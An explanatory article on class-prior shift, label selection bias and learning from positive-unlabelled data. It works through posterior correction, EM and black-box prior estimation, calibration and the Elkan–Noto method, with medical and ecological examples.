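# Class-prior shift and label selection bias in learning from partially labelled data

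## Class proportions, partial labels and the differences between training and test data

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as patients with and without a disease. It learns from training data, and people then apply it to new cases, the test data. Class-prior shift is a change in the class proportions between training and test data. Label selection bias occurs when the labelled training examples differ systematically from the rest of their class. Both are hard to notice when only some training examples have labels, because nobody can count how many cases belong to each class. Many training methods for partially labelled data also need the class proportions as an input, and a wrong value causes further errors.

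These faults can occur together when a classifier is trained on hospital records. A hospital knows which patients its doctors have diagnosed with diabetes, but it has no list of patients who certainly do not have it. The classifier learns to recognise diabetes from the patients who were diagnosed, and another hospital may then use it on a population in which diabetes is twice as common.

### Features, classes and posteriors

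An example's features are the facts about it that the classifier can use, such as a patient's age, tiredness or blurred vision. We write x for all the features of one example together. In a two-class problem, one class is called "positive" (usually the class of interest, such as having the disease) and the other "negative".

The class prior is the share of positives in a population. Here, π is the class prior in training and π′ is the class prior at test. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) uses α for the class prior, while *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses π for the share of negatives.

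Within each class the features have their own distribution, called the class-conditional distribution. It gives how common each combination of features is among the positives, p₊(x), or among the negatives, p₋(x). The whole population is a mixture:

p(x) = π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x)

The posterior is the probability that an example is positive given its features. By Bayes' rule it is the positive part of that mixture divided by the whole:

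Pr(positive | x) = π p₊(x) / [π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x)]

The class prior appears in this formula, so the posterior depends on the population as well as on the patient. Suppose a set of symptoms is three times as common among people with a disease as among people without it, which is a density ratio of 3. In a clinic where 70% of patients have the disease, the posterior for someone with these symptoms is 0.7 × 3 / (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), or 87.5%. In a clinic where 10% have it, the posterior is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25%.

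A classifier turns a posterior into a decision by using a threshold, above which it labels an example positive. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, so patients with the same symptoms are classified as ill in a clinic where the posterior is above one half and healthy in a clinic where it is below. If one kind of error is worse, the best threshold changes. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the example of cancer detection, where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

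The effect of a change in class prior depends on how much the classes overlap. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a single feature that follows a bell curve in each class, centred on 1.5 for positives and −1.5 for negatives, with variance 0.5. When the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%, the best cut-off moves from 0 to about −0.23. Keeping the old cut-off gives an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for the new one. The difference is small because the curves barely overlap. With more overlap, far more examples would lie between the old and new cut-offs.

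### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Counting positives and negatives separately gives

accuracy = π′ × (share of positives caught) + (1 − π′) × (share of negatives cleared)

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama apply the same sum to the errors and call it the risk, the general term for the expected loss on the test population. When every error has a loss of 1, the risk is one minus the accuracy.

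The same classifier can have different accuracy at different class priors. If it correctly labels 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, then among 1,000 cases with 700 positives it gets 630 positives and 210 negatives right, for an accuracy of 84%. With only 100 positives, it gets 90 positives and 630 negatives right, for an accuracy of 72%. Labelling every case negative would be 90% accurate in the second population, which is one reason to distrust accuracy when a class is rare. The proportion of flagged cases that are truly positive also changes, from 87.5% (630 of 720) in the first population to 25% (90 of 360) in the second. These are the posteriors from the clinic example, since a positive result is itself a feature three times as common among positives (90%) as among negatives (30%).

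The calculation assumes that the 90% and the 70% are the same in both populations, which is true if the distribution of features within each class is the same. If the test patients have a milder form of the disease, the 90% no longer holds.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting one half. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines AUC by averaging over the positives and over the negatives separately, so the class prior does not appear in it. The classifier above therefore has the same AUC at 70% positives as at 10%. However, AUC does not measure whether the classification threshold is well chosen.

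### Data in which only some examples carry labels

Diabetes is the standard example of a missing label that is easily misread as a negative. Teufel, Orgutsova and colleagues (2026), in *Global, Regional, and National Estimates of Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, estimate that 42.8% of adults with diabetes, some 252 million people, were undiagnosed in 2024. The diagnoses are not missing purely by chance, since the undiagnosed share was 58.7% in low-income countries and 28.9% in high-income ones.

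Conditions that doctors have noticed can still be missing from the codes that a classifier learns from. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, examined the records of 1,329,120 US Veterans, of whom 1.85% had a diagnostic code for self-harm. Reviewers used an agreed list of keywords to search the charts of 97 Veterans without a code, and found documented self-harm in 39. The team had picked one chart from each step of predicted probability, so 39 in 97 is not the rate among all uncoded Veterans. After adjusting their model to the chart review, Kumar and colleagues estimate that only 23.4% of documented cases are coded. They also note that patients with severe or specific symptoms are more likely to be labelled than patients with mild ones.

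Species sightings have the same structure. Volunteers upload a photograph of a plant with its location, which shows that the plant grew there. A place without a record may lack the plant, or nobody may have recorded it there. *SAGE* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for maps of where species live, provides about 90 million such records of 5,771 plant species for training. The records cluster near roads and in wealthy regions, and less than 7% of the Earth's 5 km grid cells contain any.

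For testing, Arens and colleagues used 53,336 plots in which surveyors had listed every plant species, so a species missing from the list counts as absent. That species may still grow elsewhere in the same map cell, because the median plot covers 100 square metres and each cell covers a square kilometre, ten thousand times as much. The average species occurs in about 0.3% of the plots, so a map showing every species as absent everywhere would be about 99.7% accurate.

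Positive-unlabelled (PU) data has labels on some of the positives and none of the negatives. PU learning trains a two-class classifier from such data. The label frequency, c, is the share of positives that are labelled. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* puts the number of Americans with diabetes at 40.1 million, of whom 29.1 million have been diagnosed, so counting a diagnosis as a label, c is about 73%. Among the Veterans, c was 23.4%.

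PU data are difficult because an unlabelled example may be either a negative or a positive that nobody labelled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a recorded diagnosis. Perhaps 100 are ill and doctors found them all, or 200 are ill and doctors found half, or 400 are ill and doctors found a quarter. The number of labels determines only the product π × c, here 10%, so distinguishing a rare disease from a badly recorded one requires a further assumption.

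PU data also arise in two ways, and formulas for one can give wrong results on the other. In the one-sample setting, some of the positives in a single pool of examples are labelled, and the rest of the pool is the unlabelled set. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario and give the example of online advertising, where users click on some of the advertisements that interest them. In the two-sample setting, also known as case-control, researchers collect the positives separately and draw the unlabelled examples from the whole population. According to *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023), the main difference is the make-up of the unlabelled set. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, and 200 of those 400 are labelled. In the one-sample setting, the unlabelled set is the remaining 800 patients, of whom 200, or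 25%, are ill. In the two-sample setting, 40% of the unlabelled set is ill because it is a fresh sample of the population.

Ordinary semi-supervised data are easier to handle than PU data because some examples of every class are labelled. For example, a radiologist might mark 500 of 10,000 scans as "tumour" or "no tumour" and leave the rest unlabelled. If the radiologist picked the 500 without regard to class, the share of tumours among them is an estimate of the class prior. This estimate isn't possible with PU data, where every label is positive.

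### What can change between training and test

A classifier can apply what it learned in training to test data only if some property of the data is the same in both. The table lists the usual cases, including the rules for labelling positives.

| What differs | Usual name | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The class proportions (π becomes π′) | Class-prior shift, label shift, prior probability shift | The distribution of features within each class |
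| How common each combination of features is | Covariate shift | The posterior for each combination of features |
| The distribution of features within a class | Concept shift, if the class proportions hold | The class proportions, and sometimes the distribution within the other class |
| Which positives carry a label, by pure chance | Selected completely at random (SCAR) | The chance of a label, c, for every positive, so labelled positives resemble all positives |
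| Which positives carry a label, depending on their features | Selected at random (SAR) | The chance of a label for positives with the same features |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish class-prior shift from covariate shift by the direction of cause. In class-prior shift, the class causes the features. A disease causes its symptoms, so when an outbreak makes the disease more common, more patients have it but the pattern of symptoms among them stays the same. Covariate shift, by their definition, occurs only where the features determine the class. They give credit card fraud as a typical example, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The mix of behaviours may change while the same behaviour still indicates fraud with the same probability. The features within a class can also change, for example when a new strain of an infection causes a cough instead of a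 fever. In 2012 they thought that a simultaneous change in the class proportions and in the distributions within the classes was impossible to solve.

It is often impossible to tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) starts from the premise that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate class-prior shift from covariate shift. For example, suppose half the training patients are ill, and 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a certain symptom. In the test data, nobody knows who is ill, but the share of patients with the symptom has fallen from 50% to 32%. If the disease has become rarer but the symptom is as common as before within each group (class-prior shift), 20% of test patients are ill, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. If the symptom has become rarer but still predicts illness as it did in training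 (covariate shift), 80% of patients with it and 20% of those without it are ill, so 0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 20% ≈ 39% of test patients are ill. Both explanations fit the data, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the disease works.

A change in the data can be both prior shift and covariate shift. For example, if every ill patient has the symptom and no healthy patient does, a fall in the disease's prevalence leaves both the posterior and the distribution within each class unchanged. To separate the two, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses "covariate shift" only for changes that also alter the distributions within the classes.

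The labelling rule can make the labelled examples misleading even when the training and test populations are identical. Under SCAR, every positive example has the same chance of being labelled. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption, SAR, under which that chance may vary with the features. They call it the propensity score, e(x). The diabetes figures fit SAR better if the features include the patient's country.

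### Faults in the ranking and faults in the threshold

If a classifier gives three ill patients scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 and three healthy patients scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody and the accuracy is 50%. The AUC is still 1 because every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, and a threshold of 0.33 would classify all six correctly. If the ill patients instead score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and the healthy ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in six of the nine ill-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. No threshold then classifies more than four of the six patients correctly, because changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

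Class-prior shift on its own is a threshold fault. Dividing the posterior by its complement gives the odds that an example is positive:

odds = π / (1 − π) × p₊(x) / p₋(x)

A new class prior changes the prior odds, which are the same for all examples, but not the likelihood ratio. It therefore multiplies every example's posterior odds by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of the examples unchanged. This is exact for the true posterior. A classifier that approximates the posterior poorly may still misrank examples for other reasons.

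Labels given completely at random have a similar effect. Suppose someone trains a classifier to predict which patients have a diagnosis, treating all the others as healthy. Under SCAR, the probability of a label is c times the posterior, so the classifier again ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are too low as estimates of who has the disease. If c is 73%, a person with a 60% chance of having diabetes has only a 44% chance of having a diagnosis, and a threshold of one half classifies that person as healthy.

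When labelling depends on the features, a classifier trained on the labels may rank examples in the wrong order. The ranking stays correct if the clearest positives are also the most likely to be labelled. Bekker and Davis describe this pattern in their survey, with the example that a disease is easier to diagnose when it causes more symptoms. The ranking can be wrong when labels depend on something else, such as where a patient lives. Teufel and colleagues' estimates imply that 41.3% of people with diabetes are diagnosed in low-income countries and 71.1% in high-income countries. If these are the chances that a person with diabetes carries a label, a patient in a low-income country with a 60% chance of having diabetes has a 25% chance of a recorded diagnosis, and a patient in a high-income country with a 40% chance of having diabetes has a 28% chance. A classifier that has learned to predict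 recorded diagnoses ranks the second patient above the first, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that order.

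## Correcting a classifier for new class proportions when all training labels are known (from 2001)

Standard training methods assume that the class proportions will be the same at test as in training. Researchers often break this assumption on purpose. In a case-control study, they recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, because a random sample of the same size would contain few ill ones. A classifier trained on this data learns as if half of all patients were ill, but only one in ten may be ill at the clinic that uses it. If every training example has a correct label and only the class proportions have changed, a short calculation corrects the classifier.

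### The posterior correction

Suppose that the clinic knows its own class prior, π′. Let s be the classifier's posterior for a patient with features x, which is correct for the training proportions, and let s′ be the posterior that is correct for the clinic. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of features among positives in two ways, once from the training population and once from the test population:

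p₊(x) = s × p(x) / π

p₊(x) = s′ × p′(x) / π′

Here p(x) and p′(x) are how common the features are in the two populations. Class-prior shift leaves p₊(x) unchanged, so the right-hand sides are equal, and

s′ = (π′ / π) × s × p(x) / p′(x)

The same steps for the negatives give

1 − s′ = ((1 − π′) / (1 − π)) × (1 − s) × p(x) / p′(x)

Nobody needs to know p(x) / p′(x), because it is the same in both lines and the two posteriors must add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the sum of the two removes it:

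s′ = (π′/π) s / [(π′/π) s + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) (1 − s)]

The same correction works with more than two classes. It multiplies each class's posterior by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then divides by the sum of these products over all classes.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the correction for two classes. He pointed out that it allows a classifier trained on one population to work on another, which relaxes an assumption behind almost all machine-learning research. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the correction for any number of classes and called it well known. Elkan's theorem is about true probabilities, so if a classifier's posteriors are wrong, the corrected ones are wrong too.

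### A worked example

Suppose a single feature x is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The proportion of positives is π = 0.5 in training and π′ = 0.1 at test. The ratio of the positive density to the negative density at x is e^(2x), so the training posterior for the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), which is one half at x = 0.

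A cut-off at 0 misses the 15.9% of positives that lie more than one standard deviation below their centre. By symmetry, it also labels 15.9% of negatives as positive. The error rate is therefore 15.9% at every class prior. At π′ = 0.1 this is worse than labelling every case negative, which is wrong for 10% of cases.

The correction multiplies the positive posterior by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the negative one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For an example at x = 0.5, the training posterior is 73.1%, and the corrected posterior is

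0.2 × 0.731 / (0.2 × 0.731 + 1.8 × 0.269) ≈ 23.2%

The corrected posterior is 50% where the training posterior is 90%, at x = ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.10. This cut-off flags 1.8% of negatives but misses 53.9% of positives, so the error rate is 0.1 × 53.9% + 0.9 × 1.8% ≈ 7.0%.

This cut-off minimises the error rate but misses more than half of the ill patients, because the error rate weighs both kinds of error equally. Elkan gives the threshold for unequal costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the classifier should flag an example when its posterior is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, which moves the cut-off back to exactly 0.

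### Estimating the new class prior by averaging posteriors

A clinic usually doesn't know π′, but it has unlabelled test data. In any population, the average posterior equals the share of positives. Saerens and colleagues used this in a procedure based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities when part of the data (here the test labels) is missing:

1. Start with π′ = π as the first guess.
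2. Correct the posterior of every test example, using the current guess in the formula above.
3. Average the corrected posteriors. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, suppose a classifier either flags a patient or doesn't. In balanced training data it flagged 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so the posterior is 0.8 for a flagged patient and 0.2 for any other. In the clinic it flags 260 of 1,000 patients, so the average posterior is (260 × 0.8 + 740 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 35.6%. With 35.6% as the class prior, the two posteriors fall to 68.9% and 12.1%, and the average over the 1,000 patients falls to 26.9%. The next round gives 21.7%, and the estimates keep falling towards 10%. At 10% the posteriors are 30.8% and 2.7%, which average 10% over the patients, so the estimate stops changing.

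Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the test features under the current guess of the class proportions. With the classifier's posteriors held fixed, EM cannot stop at a local maximum below the global one, because the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of π′ and is therefore concave. Saerens and colleagues warned that this could happen in principle, though it never did in their simulations.

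They tested the procedure on Ringnorm, an artificial problem with 20 features, using a small neural network trained on 500 cases of each class. When 10% of the test cases were positive, EM estimated 14.7% on average over ten runs. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true class prior. Always answering "negative" would have scored 90%, about the same as the uncorrected network.

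Their results on medical data were weaker. They trained on 50 cases of each class and tested on populations with 20% positives. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes data and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver data. Always answering "negative" would give 80%, which is better than both corrected figures and better than correcting with the true class prior (78.3% and 79.1%). The networks had learned poor posteriors from so few cases, and a better estimate of π′ could not fix this.

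Correcting when the class proportions haven't changed slightly lowers accuracy. On Ringnorm, with 50% positives, it fell from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the old and new class priors fit the test data. At the 1% level, the test detected every shift in their ten runs, including the one from 50% to 40%, and gave no false alarms when the proportion stayed at 50%.

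### Estimating the new class prior by counting

An older method needs no posteriors at all. If only the class proportions change, a classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, the share of test cases it flags is

0.8 π′ + 0.2 (1 − π′)

If it flags 26%, then π′ = (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this idea for modern classifiers under the name black box shift estimation (BBSE). They later learned that epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966. Saerens and colleagues had also compared their own method with it. With many classes, the single equation becomes a system of equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class.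 Solving the system gives an importance weight for each class, which is the class's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. In the example, the weights are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives.

BBSE works with a biased or inaccurate classifier if the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means the hit rate must differ from the false alarm rate. The formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies sampling error. Among 1,000 test patients, chance alone moves the flagged share by about 1.4 percentage points, which becomes an error of 2.3 points in π′ when the difference is 0.6. If the classifier flags 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the difference is only 0.1, and the typical error in π′ is about 16 points. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues also grows as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes, and it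 shrinks with more labelled and unlabelled data.

The two rates must come from labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Positive-unlabelled data need other methods partly because false alarms cannot be counted without labelled negatives.

BBSE can also give impossible estimates. If the classifier above flagged 15% of test cases, the formula would give a class prior of −8%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because training with a negative weight would favour errors on that class.

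### Shrinking uncertain weights

With few test examples, the estimated weights may be so noisy that using them is worse than ignoring the shift. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, addressed this with a method called RLLS. It estimates how far each weight is from 1, with a penalty on large departures, and then applies only part of the result:

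weight = 1 + λ × (estimated departure from 1)

If λ is 0, the training examples keep equal weights, and if λ is 1, the estimate applies in full. In the example, the estimated weights differ from 1 by −0.8 and +0.8, so λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.6 and 1.4.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also derived a rule, which omits logarithmic factors, for when to trust the weights. It depends on the largest shift to guard against and the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how well the classifier separates the classes. For a shift from 50% to 10% and 1,000 labelled examples, the rule calls for about 11 unlabelled test examples for the classifier with rates of 80% and 20%, and about 2,300 for the one with 55% and 45%. These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

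Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, show the same pattern. They trained on 1,000 images in which five of the ten digits were very rare, and tested on all ten digits in equal shares. Equal weights gave the best accuracy with a handful of unlabelled test images, a λ between 0 and 1 with 10 to 500, and the full weights with more than 1,000. RLLS beat BBSE in all their settings, though in some cases a classifier trained without any weights beat both.

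### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM assumes that the classifier's posteriors are correct. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are positive. Large neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier above outputs 0.95 and 0.05 when the true posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2, EM estimates π′ = 23.3% instead of 10%. BBSE still finds 10%, because it counts the hits and false alarms on labelled data and doesn't use the probabilities.

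The usual fix is to adjust the outputs on held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one constant, chosen so that the probabilities fit the held-out labels. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this leaves a systematic bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average predicted probability of each class did not match the class's true share, even when the test data had the same class proportions as the calibration data. This harms EM, which works by averaging those probabilities. The paper's remedy adds a constant for each class to the scaled scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that calibrating a network this way and correcting its posteriors with class priors from EM beat retraining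 with BBSE or RLLS weights.

EM and BBSE both give exactly 10% in the two-answer example with correct posteriors. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg and colleagues, 2020) places them in one framework. Both methods look for the class proportions that make the classifier's outputs in training match its outputs at test. BBSE in effect calibrates the classifier through the confusion matrix, while EM relies on a separate calibration step.

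BBSE in its basic form uses only the class the classifier predicts for each example, so it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. EM uses the scores themselves, which helps only if they are calibrated. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) adds that EM on calibrated scores gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when only a function of each test example is observed, not the example itself. Neither method can recover information that the classifier has discarded.

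### Weighting during training or correcting afterwards

Once the weights are known, one can either correct the existing classifier's posteriors or train again with importance weighting. Importance weighting gives the training data the same class proportions as the test data.

For a model that learns true posteriors, weighting the training examples is equivalent to correcting the posterior afterward. In the bell-curve example, about 73 of every 100 training examples near x = 0.5 are positive and 27 are negative. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, they count as 14.6 and 48.6, so the weighted share of positives is 23%, the same as the corrected posterior.

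A large neural network may instead memorise its training set, giving each of the 73 positives a probability near 1 and each of the 27 negatives a probability near 0. The loss on every example is then close to zero and stays small when multiplied by a weight of 0.2 or 1.8, so the weights have almost no further influence on what the network learns. Penalising large parameters or stopping training early keeps the losses away from zero and so preserves some of the weights' effect.

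Byrd and Lipton studied this in *What is the effect of importance weighting in deep learning?* (2019). According to Zhang and colleagues, they found that the effect of the weights diminishes in later passes through the training data. In the same year, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues noted that weights might not change a network that fits its training data perfectly, and they called the general case an open problem. RLLS weights did improve the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the gain grew with the size of the shift, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that importance weighting is proven ineffective for deep networks is too general. A safer claim is that the benefit depends on how closely the network fits its training data.

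Elkan had already argued against changing the training data for older kinds of classifier. He proved that if the learning method uses a threshold of 0.5 and the desired threshold is t, the negatives should count t / (1 − t) times as much. In the bell-curve example t is 0.9, so each negative should count nine times. But he argued that this change achieves little. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so extra negatives alter only its estimate of the class prior. When a decision tree is grown, one common type of splitting rule chooses the same splits at any class balance, and other rules choose similar ones. Pruning is an exception, because if all classes but one are rare, a standard method often reduces the tree to a single node that gives the same answer for every example. Elkan advised training on the data as they are and then making decisions from the estimated probabilities.

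Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. This suggests that resampling did not improve the ranking of the examples.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, 1,000 balanced examples are about as informative as 610 equally weighted ones. Weighting has an advantage when the model is too simple to fit the posterior everywhere, because the weights affect which errors it avoids. Otherwise, correcting the classifier's outputs after training is the better default. It needs no retraining, so a company can use a single classifier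 for ten clinics with different class priors.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose LEIP, which replaces EM's repeated averaging with counting. It first counts the predicted classes of the test examples on which the classifier is most confident. If the lowest hit rate of any class on held-out data is 80%, this group is the most confident 80% of test examples. LEIP then goes through the remaining examples in order of falling confidence, correcting each posterior with the class proportions counted so far and adding the most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects the posteriors of all examples with the resulting proportions and counts again.

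They compared it with EM and RLLS on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, drawing 50 random sets of test proportions at each level of shift. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000, for the strongest shift on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images for calibration. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own constant.

| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
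| None | 6.07 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.80 | 13.45 | 12.58 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 7.44 | 4.97 | 3.83 |
| Vector scaling | 7.44 | 2.83 | 2.32 |

Good calibration reduces EM's error by a factor of seven but hardly affects RLLS. LEIP improves on EM in every row, but by much less than good calibration does.

LEIP counts the classifier's own labels (pseudo-labels) as if they were true, so it relies on the classifier being accurate. In the bell-curve example, where the classes overlap heavily, the best cut-off at π′ = 0.1 flags only 6.2% of cases. Counting labels would therefore give an estimate of 6.2% positives even if the last pass had started from the correct 10%, whereas averaging the posteriors would give 10%.

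Better estimates of the class proportions did not improve classification much in these experiments. Under the strongest shift, correcting the posteriors raised accuracy slightly but markedly lowered the average hit rate across classes. Under milder shifts, the difference in accuracy was not significant. The correction avoids false alarms for rare classes by missing more of their members, which also explains the bell-curve example. Someone who cares about the rare classes should set unequal misclassification costs before applying the new class prior.

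*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) keeps EM but changes the averaging step. It adds a term for each class that acts like imaginary extra cases, and resets these terms in every round in proportion to the current estimate. An online version processes the classifier's outputs as they arrive.

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the class proportion itself, with a margin of error. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) shows how to estimate averages in the test population with confidence intervals. The estimator averages predictions over the unlabelled test data, then corrects for the prediction errors seen in the labelled data, weighting each error by the importance weight of its true outcome. To estimate these weights, the method starts with a rough guess and applies a procedure that converges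 to the right weights even if the guess is wrong. Repeating the procedure with its own output as the starting point gives the most precise estimate that the data allow.

In their simulation with 500 observations, weighting by an incorrect guess gave a mean squared error of 0.258 for the test average. The error was 0.018 with their earlier estimator, 0.014 with the new one, and 0.013 when they supplied the true weights. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true average in about 96% of 1,000 runs.

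They also counted plankton in underwater photographs, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and 329,832 unlabelled ones from 2014. Prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method that also uses labelled data to correct for prediction errors, estimated 39,176 plankton with a 95% interval 8,466 wide. The new method estimated 39,152 with an interval 433 wide. Simple weighting gave an interval 578 wide, so most of the narrowing did not depend on the new estimator. The narrow intervals all rely on the assumption that plankton and the other matter in the water looked the same to the camera in both years. If their appearance changed, the true count could be far outside the interval.

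## Learning from positive and unlabelled examples under random labelling (from 1998)

EM and BBSE both start from a classifier trained on labelled examples of both classes, so a hospital that has only a list of diagnosed patients can use neither.

Labelled positives show which symptoms people with diabetes have, but not whether those symptoms are unusual. If 60% of diagnosed patients are tired, tiredness is a useful sign only when it is less common in the whole population. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, showed that learning from positives requires extra information about the distribution of the examples, and defined a formal model in which unlabelled examples provide it. Ecologists have the same problem with records of species sightings, called presence-only data. A common remedy is to choose some places as "pseudo-absences" and treat the species as missing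 there. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, point out that this method doesn't specify where the pseudo-absences should be or how many to use.

### Dividing by the label frequency

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, began with a classifier that anyone can train on such data, one that separates labelled examples from unlabelled ones. It learns the probability that an example has a label. Only positives have labels, so

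Pr(labelled | x) = Pr(positive | x) × Pr(labelled | positive, x)

Under SCAR the last factor is c for every x, and dividing by it gives the posterior:

Pr(positive | x) = Pr(labelled | x) / c

If c is 50%, a label probability of 30% means a posterior of 60%. No label probability can exceed c, because no posterior can exceed 1. A threshold of one half on the posterior is equivalent to a threshold of c/2 on the label probability, which is 25% in this example.

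SCAR also makes it possible to measure the hit rate, because the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. If a classifier flags 80% of the labelled positives held back from training, it flags about 80% of all positives. As Bekker and Davis point out, someone who only needs to catch a certain share of positives can therefore choose the threshold without knowing c.

In other cases c has to be estimated. If a patient's features make the disease certain, the posterior is 1 and the label probability equals c. Elkan and Noto therefore estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples. This works if every labelled patient's features make the disease certain. If the classes overlap, some labelled patients have features that many healthy people share, and the average underestimates c because it equals c times the mean posterior among positives.

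In the bell-curve example with equally common classes, the mean posterior among positives is 77.5%. If c is 0.5, the method estimates it as about 0.39.

With an estimate ĉ in place of c, the classifier flags every example whose label probability exceeds ĉ/2, or equivalently whose posterior exceeds ĉ/(2c). In the bell-curve example, this lowers the effective threshold from 50% to 39%, and the error rate rises only from 15.9% to 16.5%. Larger errors in ĉ matter more. If ĉ is half the true value, the classifier flags every example with a posterior above 25%, and if ĉ is at least twice the true value, it flags none. The ranking of the examples stays the same in all these cases, because a wrong ĉ changes only the threshold.

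Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest output on any held-out example as the estimate. This avoids the bias from overlap if some examples are clearly positive, but it depends on a single output, which may be high by chance. They preferred the average because it varies less from sample to sample.

Their other method uses c to weight the unlabelled examples. Among unlabelled examples with features x, the share of positives is

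w(x) = (1 − c)/c × Pr(labelled | x) / (1 − Pr(labelled | x))

With c = 0.5 and a label probability of 0.3, w is 0.43. This is lower than the posterior of 0.6 because half of the positives with these features are labelled, so they are not in the unlabelled set. The method adds each unlabelled example to the training data twice, as a positive with weight 0.43 and as a negative with weight 0.57, and then trains a second classifier.

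They tested both methods on protein records. The positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database, and the unlabelled set was 4,906 records from a general one. Manual checking found 348 positives in the unlabelled set. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, reached 96.00% accuracy when trained on the true labels. Dividing by c gave 94.97% and weighting gave 95.68%. The best earlier method, which searches for a suitable penalty on the unlabelled examples, gave 94.65% and needed 621 training runs, while the new methods needed one or two. The differences matter more to an expert who reads the flagged records. At 100 false alarms, the older method misses 9.6% of the positives and weighting misses 7.6%.

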